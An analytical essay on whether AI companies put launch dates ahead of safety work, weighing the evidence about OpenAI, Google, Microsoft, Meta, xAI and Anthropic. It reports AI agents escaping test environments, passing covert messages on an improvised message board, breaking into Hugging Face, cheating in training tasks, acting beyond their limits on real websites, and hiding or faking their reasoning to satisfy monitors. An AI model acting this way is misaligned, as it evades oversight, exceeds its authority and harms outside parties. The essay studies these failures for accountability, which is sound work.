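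The verdict decided nothing about safety, so OpenAI can't cite it as proof that it handled the DSB reviews properly. A win for Musk wouldn't have settled the question either, because jurors could have found that OpenAI had betrayed a charity without deciding why anyone skipped a review. The trial did produce sworn evidence from people who had until then mostly spoken through reporters.

### How many sources there are

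The GPT-4 Turbo story appears in Sutskever's memo, Hagey's book, McCauley's testimony and Molo's questions to Schizer, but all four versions may go back to Murati. Sutskever got it from her, the directors got it from her or from Sutskever's memo, and Molo was working from the evidence in the case. If all four do go back to Murati, they count as one source.

Murati at least took part in the conversation, and she repeated her account under oath. She had also wanted Altman to remain chief executive in 2023, which makes a long-standing plan to destroy him unlikely. However, she now runs a competing AI company. Her screenshots may be stronger evidence than her memory if they include Kwon's own words from the time. Kwon is the obvious second source, and a court could still question him.

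Sutskever's incentives are mixed. He also runs a competitor, but he had reasons to go easy on OpenAI: he testified that he still had a financial interest in the company and that it was probably paying his legal fees. His evidence is useful mainly for showing how the memo came about. He got "most or all" of its screenshots from Murati and did not think to question other people named in it. He sent it in a form that would disappear because he feared a leak.

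The New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz in April 2026. According to Tech Brew, it relied heavily on Sutskever's memos and on more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, a former OpenAI research leader who now heads Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *‘Almost a sociopathic lack of concern’* treats the overlap between the memos and the notes as a sign that the concerns had more than one source. That is reasonable for general doubts about Altman's honesty. But Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020, two years before the first DSB episode, so notes from his time there can't confirm anything about GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o. For those models, the memos again rely on Murati.

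According to Al-Sibai's *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*, Hagey's book draws on dozens of interviews with insiders. That is an impressive number for the whole book, but only a few people could have known about any one decision by the Deployment Safety Board (DSB). The OpenAI Files, a critical dossier that two watchdog groups published online in 2025, mostly collects what news organisations had already reported, according to Fortune (2025), so it is useful as an index but should not count as a source.

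The counts below treat people who probably learned of an event from each other as one source.

| Episode | Known problem | Safety work cut or overridden | Date as a reason | Independent sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 features, 2022 | Missing approvals | Unclear whether OpenAI released them unapproved | No evidence | 1: Toner |
| GPT-4 in India, 2022 | Missed review | Yes, by Microsoft | Possible | 2: Microsoft, and OpenAI staff |
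| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Doubt about whether a review was needed | Disputed | Possible | 1: Murati |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Too little time | Time cut, tests reportedly completed | Yes | 2: anonymous staff, and the company |
| Computing promise, 2023–24 | Unsolved control of future systems | Yes, if the sources are right | No evidence | 1: people close to the team, including Leike |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Testers' unease | Yes | No evidence | 2: the company, and anonymous staff |

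The three episodes with two sources are also the three in which a company admitted something. Without those admissions, the evidence for each would come only from staff who may have been repeating one another.

Murati's role in these accounts is also more complicated than the usual contrast between Altman and the people who cared about safety suggests. She challenged him over GPT-4 Turbo, but she also agreed to the plan for GPT-4o and, according to Kahn's sources, took part in denying Leike's team computing power. An investigator who interviews her should ask about all three.

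The evidence is weakest for the fourth element, repetition. The table contains several lapses in safety work, but we have good evidence that a launch date compressed that work only for GPT-4o. Saunders's remark and the later reports of shorter testing periods suggest that it happened at other times too. Critics also chose these episodes because something had gone wrong, and OpenAI released many other models and updates in the same years. The DSB's minutes would help here too, since they should cover the launches nobody complained about.

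## OpenAI in 2026: warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

Investigators know more about the events of 2026 because OpenAI has published a timeline of them. In July, AI models OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August, lists what staff and monitoring tools had detected beforehand. OpenAI had good reason to get the dates right. Attorneys general from 15 states had already asked it to preserve evidence, and Alabama's had just sent it a subpoena, according to WIRED.

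The models were working as agents, which carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. OpenAI was testing their hacking ability, mainly with a set of tasks called ExploitGym, and had switched off some safeguards to see everything the models could do. Since May, agents had been leaving notes for one another in an internal store of software packages, using it as what OpenAI calls an improvised message board.

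| Date in 2026 | What people or monitors noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Staff apparently did not tell security leaders |
| 27 June | A monitor flagged suspicious scanning of the internal network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
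| 5 July | After the software store crashed, responders found that someone had taken administrator's control of it | OpenAI took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and began repairs |
| 7 July | | OpenAI restarted its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an unknown attacker had broken in | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were safe |
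| 19 July | A monitor flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | The next day OpenAI connected its agents with the attack and told Hugging Face |

By 27 June OpenAI's responders had found the message board, and the company still had two weeks to prevent the attack. It doesn't explain why the on-call staff let the run continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's account contains essentially no reasoning by its employees. One innocent explanation is that the alarm came from a hacking test, where staff expect to see activity that looks like hacking. If so, they made a mistake similar to that of the General Motors engineers who classed stalling cars as a convenience problem.

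OpenAI responded much more strongly on 5 July. It removed the shared password that agents had used, blocked the routes it knew about, and reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes the software. But it restarted the tests two days after finding the takeover, and on 8 July agents reached the internet again. Either a sincere repair that missed something or a hurried one could explain this. To tell which it was, an investigator would need to know whether anyone had asked for a longer stop.

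Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the account by saying that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". Only the failure to act fits the accusation that developers put release dates ahead of known safety problems, because OpenAI may not have known about a problem if it missed the warning.

### The e-mails

On 29 September Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman of the New York Times reported (in a story reprinted by the Straits Times) that two OpenAI employees had warned executives by e-mail months before the attack. The employees worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during the tests meant to measure their abilities and make them secure. Executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the company could release the models on time. The employees said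 that OpenAI added no security measures.

This answer is the most direct public evidence that OpenAI put a release date ahead of safety, because it gives the date as a reason for turning down a safety request. But the reporters explicitly attribute only the employees' side of the exchange to messages they had seen. They may have read the executives' answer too, or the employees may have described it from memory.

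The answer is stronger evidence if an executive wrote it than if the employees were paraphrasing a conversation. Suppose that executives who refused monitoring because of the release date would cite the date 50 per cent of the time, and that executives who simply thought monitoring unnecessary would cite it 10 per cent of the time, perhaps to end the discussion politely. A written answer would then have a likelihood ratio of 5. In a conversation, the employees might have heard "we're busy" as "the launch comes first", so a ratio of 2 might be fairer for a paraphrase. An investigator could improve on these invented figures by reading the thread.

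凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a Chinese account of the same article, adds that staff had raised concerns about testing for months and had asked whether the software OpenAI uses to manage daily security work had flaws. The two employees said that each time the company ignored the question or acted too slowly. Staff told the newspaper that Greg Brockman, the president, and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many everyday security decisions, and that Sam Altman was not closely involved. The article doesn't identify the executives who answered the e-mails, so it doesn't establish whether either man was one of them.

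OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety concern seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He said it had slowed some development and recognised that it needed to improve its safety practices faster. His reply, as 凤凰网 reports it, neither confirms nor denies what the executives wrote. OpenAI presumably has a copy of the full exchange, which would have been strong evidence if it showed a different answer. But the company may have had reasons not to publish its staff's e-mails while several states were investigating.

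### Applying the four elements

The accusation could refer to any of three decisions.

| Decision | Knowledge | Safety work cut or overridden | Release date as a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering the e-mails, months before July | Executives had received the warning | They added no protection, according to the employees | Yes, if the reported answer is accurate |
| Continuing the run on 27 June | On-call staff knew about the message board, but leaders apparently did not | The test continued despite an alarm | No evidence |
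| Restarting the tests on 7 July | Responders knew about the takeover of the software store | OpenAI had made repairs, but too few | No evidence |

No published evidence shows that executives knew agents were escaping and kept going because of a launch. In the first decision, the executives who mentioned the release date had received a warning about monitoring. In the other two, the people who saw agents misbehave were, as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, different people, and nobody has reported that they mentioned a date.

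The second element also takes an unusual form here. Critics complained that OpenAI had rushed a safety test of GPT-4o. ExploitGym was also a safety test, which OpenAI uses to decide what protections a model needs, but the complaint this time is that the company ran it without protecting the outside world from the models. Stopping the run on 27 June would have postponed some safety work in order to do other safety work, which may be one reason the on-call staff let it continue.

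To show that the problem was repeated, the New York Times relies partly on outside security researchers. In July researchers at the firm Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems. Stuckey at first belittled their efforts in a shared chat channel, then apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation said that his team's report of a flaw exposing ChatGPT users' conversations made no progress until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company. These incidents support a claim that OpenAI responded badly to security warnings, but they don't help to show that it put launches first, because neither Wardle nor the Hacktron researchers described a launch that a quicker answer would have delayed.

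### Whether the e-mails concerned the gap that mattered

OpenAI's account supports the two employees' complaint about monitoring during tests. The company had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it had mostly used this software on agents that write code for its staff, and much less on research and testing. It has since extended the software to training and tests. OpenAI estimates that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, so better monitoring during tests might have prevented the attack.

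But the match isn't exact. OpenAI's existing monitors raised alarms on 27 June and 5 July, and the attack still happened because of what people did next. More alarms might have led to the same advice. OpenAI now also expects its staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Under that rule, the on-call staff on 27 June would have needed a reason to continue the run rather than a reason to stop it. The two employees' warning was very accurate if they had asked for a rule like this, but much less closely related to the attack if they had asked for better records of test results.

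The estimate of a day's warning may also be too high. OpenAI built the wider system after it knew what the agents had done, and a known kind of misbehaviour is easier to recognise. A system built in the spring might have missed the notes on the message board or rated them as unimportant.

An investigator can also test the motive by looking at how quickly OpenAI changed its monitoring. OpenAI had extended it by 26 August, five weeks after disclosing the attack, so the work was feasible. It had also paused much of its model development for two weeks to strengthen its defences, as Seetharaman reported for Reuters. Better protection therefore competed with new models for time and people, as we would expect from the executives' reported answer. However, this doesn't show that the executives would have agreed to the monitoring if the release had been a month later, since they may have thought it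 unnecessary until the attack. The best evidence would be an estimate from the spring of what the monitoring would cost and how long it would take, with somebody's comments on it.

### What leaders understood

OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Stuckey had already written on X, in a post quoted by WIRED, that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point". He added that his investigators' theory that day was very different from what the company later learned.

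Both statements concern only the message board, and neither man nor company has claimed that leaders were unaware of the takeover of the software store. It would be surprising if no senior person knew, because responders had opened a security incident, taken an important internal service offline and contacted its maker. A leader who learned that day that agents in a hacking test had seized control of an internal server would have had a serious warning even without hearing about the notes. But a leader who believed that an ordinary flaw had caused the problem and that engineers had fixed it could have approved the restart in good faith. Stuckey's remark about a different theory fits that possibility, although he made it after the attack and had his own conduct to defend.

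OpenAI's statement also covers only the leaders who deal with incidents, not the research managers who ran the tests or the executives who received the e-mails. An investigator should ask each group separately what it knew.

There is better evidence that the information did not reach senior leaders in time. The internal team saw the message board in late May and the responders saw it on 27 June, yet the responsible leaders apparently still hadn't heard of it on 6 July. When WIRED asked why, a spokesperson repeated that, with hindsight, the company could have responded earlier. OpenAI now plans to define which kinds of misbehaviour staff must report to senior people and to clarify who has the right to pause a test, which suggests that its rules had been unclear. If the on-call staff did not know that they could stop a research run, or whom to ask, they may have let it continue without thinking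 about any launch.

OpenAI may be right that these signs are clearer in hindsight. As with the O-rings, much depends on how far they stood out from other warnings in the same weeks. If staff had already investigated dozens of cases of agents passing messages or reaching the internet, and had found nearly all of them harmless, the advice of 27 June was an understandable mistake.

### A prototype with no release date

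OpenAI says the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that only a few of its staff used and that it never intended to release. If so, nobody was rushing that model to customers. The claim should be easy to check against OpenAI's records, because a planned product normally has a name, a launch team and a provisional date.

The claim weakens the accusation about the June and July tests more than the one about the e-mails. If executives had refused to monitor the whole test environment because they wanted to release another model on time, the prototype would have gone unmonitored too, even though it had no launch date of its own. But if employees had asked only for closer monitoring of one product that was about to come out, the refusal may have made no difference to the prototype. The newspaper says the e-mails were about OpenAI's "newest" models, which could fit either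 case.

A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part in the attack. By the start of September it was OpenAI's most advanced public model. An investigator should find out when OpenAI released it and whether the tests of early July were part of that release. If OpenAI still needed the results to launch the model, it had a reason to restart the tests quickly on 7 July, but that explanation fails if customers were already using it.

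Research prototypes also contribute to later products. OpenAI had trained this one to work for long periods and cooperate with other agents, and WIRED connects such persistent models with the company's plans for always-on agents. On 19 July, agents running another internal model took control of some of OpenAI's own systems. That model was from the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was then planning as its next model, but its final training was different and OpenAI did not intend to release it. Seetharaman reports that Astra took no part in the Hugging Face attack. A research team can be under pressure to finish on time because a product depends on its work, but anyone making that accusation here would have to name the product and show how delaying these tests would have held it up.

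### Competition and underestimation

Other insiders give competition as a reason. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that staff had complained to its leaders and directors about lax security since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Some staff came to believe that managers cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote publicly that the leaders of AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

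These complaints were mainly about outsiders stealing OpenAI's technology. For example, anyone at the company with access to its code could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work separate and restricts access to it. The five accounts don't confirm that the two e-mails were right about testing, because a company that is careless about theft can still be strict about containing its models. They are somewhat better evidence about priorities, because preventing theft and preventing agents from escaping require some of the same engineers. One of Reuters' sources said that in August a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure. If so, OpenAI could have assigned people to this work earlier but chose to use them elsewhere.

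Even this shows general pressure to move fast, not that a particular date decided anything. The staff who blamed competition were also describing an impression from meetings. They could help an investigator more by recalling which proposal managers turned down and the reason those managers gave. OpenAI spokeswoman Elana Widmann said that the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme working.

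Brockman has offered a different explanation, writing in a September blog post that the attack "showed that we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models", according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. If executives thought the models could not escape, they did not knowingly accept the danger. This explanation is plausible, since OpenAI described the attack as the first known case of its kind, and the agents got past the barriers it relied on by finding previously unknown flaws.

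But the explanation doesn't fully answer the two employees, who had warned that OpenAI was not monitoring its tests well enough to measure what the models could do. If they were right, the company may have underestimated its models partly because it ignored their warning. OpenAI also knew that models look for ways to cheat on tests, because it had studied this behaviour for about a decade. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that ExploitGym's designers had suspected a few of its tasks were impossible, and an impossible task gives a persistent model a strong incentive to cheat. So OpenAI had reason to expect the attempt, even if the agents' success surprised it. The company could support Brockman's account by publishing its pre-test forecasts of the models' hacking ability.

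### What METR and Redwood Research could examine

The outside inquiry can't settle these questions, because it dealt with the agents' behaviour and not with managers' decisions. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had planned a single two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back so that it could answer their questions and give them more complete data.

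OpenAI limited METR's examination to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the team's observation in late May. Nearly all the records METR's investigators read dated from 7 July or later, so they could say little about the alarm of 27 June or the repairs of 5 July. Their terms also excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for reform. They did not see the company's account before it was published or check its claims, so their work does not confirm that leaders were unaware of the message board.

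METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000 for its analysis. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from omissions they point out in the text. They also admit that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing, but they stand by their findings. The inquiry is good evidence of what the agents did in those few days, when they sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files.

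Two of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation, Korbak and colleagues write. They could probably explain which records exist, although they still have confidentiality duties.

### Records that would show the motive

An investigator who could obtain only a few documents should ask for these:

- **The whole e-mail exchange with the two employees.** It would show which models and tests they meant, what protection they wanted, who answered, and whether the answer mentioned a date in writing.
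- **The release schedule on the day of that answer.** If no launch was near, the executives' reference to releasing on time would be hard to explain. If one was, the investigator could check whether it later moved for other reasons.
- **The on-call log for 27 June.** It should contain the severity rating, the reason for letting the run continue, and the names of anyone the staff consulted.
- **The approval to restart on 7 July.** A request to wait, and a reply saying that a team needed its results by a certain day, would connect the release date with the attack. An engineer's note that the repairs had passed a test would support OpenAI's account.
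- **The plan for the ExploitGym runs.** It should name the people who wanted the results and what they needed them for.

OpenAI's lawyers may resist handing over some of these records. Outside counsel took part in the response, and OpenAI retained the security firm CrowdStrike, which helped validate the findings, to assist counsel. The company may therefore argue that the resulting analysis is confidential. But in American law, a company can't usually make an existing e-mail or log confidential by giving it to a lawyer later. California could request the originals in discovery, and Alabama may already have asked for some of them in its subpoena. The employees who wrote the two e-mails know the date, subject line and recipients, so that exchange would be the easiest of these records to request.

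## Evidence about Google, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Anthropic

No exchange like that one has become public from any other frontier AI developer. Insiders at Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI have described warnings that managers overruled or set aside, and Anthropic has published a lot about its own failures. But most of this evidence is about competition, users' attention or the owner's preferences, and very little of it refers to a launch date.

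### Google

The best insider evidence about Google is more than three years old. Weeks after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red" and hurried to build a rival. They announced their chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented its AI version of Bing. Bard opened to the public on 21 March. In April, Davey Alba and Julia Love of Bloomberg described the weeks before the launch, using internal messages and interviews with 18 current and former employees. One tester had called Bard a "pathological liar". Another wrote that its answers about scuba diving could get someone killed. A third asked colleagues not to launch it, in a message that nearly 7,000 people saw.

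Bloomberg also reported that Jen Gennai, who led the team that checked products against Google's AI principles, overruled her own reviewers when they concluded that Bard could cause harm and was not ready. Gennai responded that the decision was not hers alone. She said she added to the reviewers' list of risks and sent it to senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch with more safeguards.

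Gennai didn't dispute that reviewers had objected and that leaders went ahead, so there is good evidence that leaders knew of the objections and overrode them. It is less certain that they did so to meet a release date. According to Bloomberg, Gennai had told colleagues in December that they might have to compromise in order to release products faster, but that remark links lower standards to speed in general, not to the 21 March date. Google also called Bard an experiment and admitted people gradually from a waiting list, as we would expect from a firm that sincerely releases products to learn from them. An investigator could compare the reviewers' first draft with the version that reached senior leaders to see whether anyone had softened the objection.

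Much less has come out since. The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter had two signatories from Google DeepMind but didn't describe any Google launch. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) includes the case of Timnit Gebru, who lost her job as a leader of Google's ethical AI team in 2020 after refusing to retract her findings. That dispute was about whether she could publish a research paper and didn't involve a launch. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) lists Google and Meta among the companies whose models escaped from test environments in the summer of 2026, but the escapes don't show what managers knew beforehand.

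### Microsoft

Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, tested image generators in his spare time. In December 2023 he reported a way around the safeguards of DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model behind Microsoft's Copilot Designer. Microsoft told him to report it to OpenAI. He then published an open letter asking OpenAI to withdraw the model, but deleted the letter when Microsoft's lawyers told him to. In January 2024 he wrote to members of Congress and Washington State's attorney general, and in March to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board. He said Copilot Designer produced violent and sexualised images in response to harmless requests, and that Microsoft had refused to withdraw it or change its age rating.

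Microsoft replied that it had internal channels for such reports and wanted to address employees' concerns. OpenAI said the technique Jones had found did not get past its safety systems. But within days of CNBC's report on his March letters, Microsoft blocked several of the requests he had complained about. That speed suggests at least part of the repair was easy, which makes the earlier three months harder to explain.

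Jones's dated letters are good evidence that Microsoft had received a warning. They can't show that it was protecting a launch date, because Copilot Designer was already on sale when he began testing it. He also didn't work on the product, so he was in a poor position to know why its managers left it up. Microsoft's admission that it tested GPT-4 in India before the DSB had reviewed the model is more relevant to release dates, although its reason for not waiting is unknown.

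### Meta

In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots were allowed to say. The rules, which Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved, allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, but said that the passages allowing such conversations were errors that contradicted its policies, and that it had removed them.

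That explanation is possible, since people who approve a long document may not read every example. It is harder to apply to internal messages that New Mexico obtained for its lawsuit against Meta and that became public in January 2026. In early 2024, Meta's child-safety managers objected to plans for romantic chatbots. One employee wrote that colleagues had pushed hard to let parents switch the chatbots off, but that the managers of the AI product had refused and said the decision was Mark Zuckerberg's. Meta replied that the state had chosen its documents selectively, and that even these showed that Zuckerberg wanted to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users.

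The messages show that specialists warned of a specific danger and did not get the protection they wanted. The evidence about Zuckerberg is second-hand, because the employee was repeating what other managers had said. An investigator would want the notes of whatever meeting he attended.

None of this is evidence about a release date. A rule that permits romantic conversations applies for as long as the product is available, and nothing suggests that Meta would have written a stricter one if it had launched the chatbots a month later. The likelier motive is engagement, meaning the time people spend with a product. The closest thing to a complaint about haste came from employees who told the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that Zuckerberg, while pressing for looser limits, had said he missed out on Snapchat and TikTok and would not miss out on this. Meta denied that he had resisted safeguards.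 Parental controls take time to build, so the launch date may have been a reason to leave them out, but showing this would require the engineers' estimate and the schedule.

Voss reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to a proposed settlement of up to $17 billion with 51 attorneys general, without having to admit wrongdoing. The attorneys general had alleged that Meta designed Facebook and Instagram to make children and teenagers use them compulsively. Voss presents this as part of a pattern of product timelines taking priority over safety findings, but the allegation is about the design of social networks and doesn't depend on when Meta launched them.

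### xAI

From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs, some of them children, and it often did. In January, X limited image generation to paying subscribers, then blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Elon Musk, who controls both companies, said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had made, and that Grok refused illegal requests.

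Insiders had already seen weaknesses that could explain the scandal. People familiar with the company told the Washington Post that xAI's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025. CNN reported that three safety staff had left in the weeks before the scandal, and that Musk had complained in a meeting about restrictions on Grok's image generator. Former employees told The Verge that Musk regarded safety measures as a kind of censorship.

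These accounts are anonymous, and the former employees may have known one another, so an investigator can't count each account as independent evidence. But they match Musk's public statements about censorship, which makes them more credible. They support the claims that xAI did little safety work and that Musk, its owner, knew about the restrictions he opposed. If he objected to the restrictions on principle, he would have objected even without a deadline. A safety team of three would also have done limited work without a deadline, although Musk could have hired more people.

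Outside assessments of xAI are also unfavourable. Reviewers in a comparison summarised by Axios found that xAI and Meta had risk-management frameworks but no commitments to safety monitoring, and had shown no evidence of more than minimal spending on safety research. The reviewers were judging what the companies publish. Rosie Campbell, who said in court that she considered OpenAI more careful than xAI, was also judging xAI from outside.

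### Anthropic's change of policy

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had committed in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to stop developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate protections in place before the models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic published a new version of the policy on 24 February 2026, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the pledge was gone.

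Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its tests no longer showed clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, and a long laboratory trial was also inconclusive. Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. One company alone might also be unable to provide some of the protections required at higher levels, such as security against the most capable state hackers. An executive, whom Voss identifies as chief science officer Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

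Anthropic therefore admits that competition influenced its safety rules. It did not mention a launch, and the change did not cut a test. But the change will make it harder for an investigator to show later that Anthropic broke its own rule by not pausing. The new version does require risk reports every three to six months, which should leave a dated record of what the company believed.

Anthropic wrote that it was changing the policy before its models reached the higher levels. In the same month it was already training Mythos Preview, which turned out to be its most powerful model so far. If early tests had suggested by 24 February that this model would trigger the old promise, the change would look much worse. The evaluation log for that month would show whether they had. Anthropic has since changed the policy again, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on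 8 July.

### Anthropic's own incident reports

The closest Anthropic comes to the accusation is in its post of 31 August 2026, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which discusses reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. If a task has a flaw that lets the model cheat, training can reward cheating. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing these environments faster than its systems could check them. Human reviewers had also dismissed some automated warnings as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in use for longer. Anthropic had also accidentally used the models' written reasoning in some training runs, which it tries to avoid because it may teach a model to hide what it is doing.

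To find out how much such flaws matter, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that were open to cheating. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. None of the production models Anthropic tested in the same simulations behaved as badly.

So people at Anthropic knew in the spring that their checks were falling behind. The company doesn't say that anyone asked to slow production earlier, or that a launch was the reason for the pace. But in April it froze all changes to the production environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features. In February it had thrown away three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model showed signs of cheating.

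These decisions are better evidence of caution than anything an AI developer did after July 2026, because no outsiders were demanding them yet. The same is true of Anthropic's refusal in April, reported in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), to release Mythos Preview to the public before it had safeguards for the model's hacking abilities. But the account of the freeze comes from Anthropic itself, which gave it a month after disclosing that its models had broken into real computer systems. Anthropic could support its account by publishing the release schedule from March and showing which launches moved.

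Several of Anthropic's other disclosures don't show that it knew about a safety problem before release. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained access to someone else's system during a hacking test, because an outside partner had mistakenly left the test connected to the internet. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February but found the incident only in August, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It had missed the relevant records in a first search of about 141,000 transcripts, and later scanned about 481 million.

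The company had also overlooked the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers, and its bioweapon filters were switched off there. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic later raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". This looks like a serious oversight, but it would fit the accusation only if someone had pointed out the gap earlier.

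Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes milder cases. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions on data, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) adds that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide. Anthropic said that the cases had minimal real-world impact and that it had notified the agencies and restricted some internet access during testing. To connect any of these cases with a release, an investigator would need to know when staff first noticed each kind of behaviour and which models Anthropic launched afterwards.

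### Anthropic's delays

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks, but reporters disagree about what he was delaying. CyberScoop describes a pause in the public release of the latest model, with limits on employees' use of it. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, writes that Anthropic was postponing the training. Amodei had also mentioned a restriction on internal use of one model and an earlier pause in releases because the classifiers that detect misuse were not good enough. These are separate decisions, and a delay to training may not delay a launch if the schedule has slack.

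In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. The November delay is moderate evidence for this. Ortutay reports that no specific incident prompted it. But Anthropic had completed its record stock market flotation eleven days earlier, and the same announcement might have cost it more in October. After a summer of break-ins, it was also under some of the same outside pressure as OpenAI.

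Anthropic had sounded less cautious just before the flotation. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September the company said its new models would interrupt medical and biological questions 85 per cent less often, and that some users would see about 60 per cent fewer interruptions over cybersecurity. This may simply mean that fewer harmless requests are interrupted by mistake. The important figure is how many dangerous requests got through before and after the change, especially since Anthropic later decided that its classifiers weren't ready for more capable models.

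### Fears about unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said the models were difficult or impossible to control in tests, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it to satisfy monitors. Some of the people thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared executives would put profits ahead of safety.

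That fear is about decisions the executives have not yet made. Nobody in the article describes a launch that went ahead despite these problems, or a test that managers cut. The models remain unreleased, which so far counts slightly in the companies' favour. An investigator would have to ask the employees what they had seen executives do that made them afraid. Several employees said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, but an example of a warning that an executive had dismissed would be much more useful than this general impression.

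An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage. Both replies are mostly about the future, although Anthropic said it had already delayed a model's training.

The article may become more valuable later because it shows that people at both companies had recognised a hazard in these models by November 2026. If either company released one of them unchanged, it could not easily claim ignorance. Employees could strengthen that record by writing down now which model they mean, which test it fails and what would change their minds.

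Safety work may also be rushed to meet a date for internal use rather than public release. Some people at both companies want to keep the best models for internal use, and Anthropic already does this with one of them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used the unreleased model heavily for coding and other work. Outsiders may never learn when employees start using such a model.

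### Why most of the evidence is about OpenAI

What outsiders know about each company depends a lot on how they found out.

| Firm | Strongest insider evidence | How it came out | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Reviewers' objection to Bard | Employees talked to reporters | Knowledge and an override, with the date possible |
| Microsoft | Jones's warnings about Copilot Designer | A named employee wrote to officials | Knowledge, but after release |
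| Meta | Chatbot rules and staff messages | A leak and a state's lawsuit | Knowledge and an override, for engagement |
| xAI | Accounts of a tiny safety team | Anonymous staff talked to reporters | Thin safety work |
| Anthropic | Unchecked training environments | The company published it | Knowledge, and checks that fell behind |

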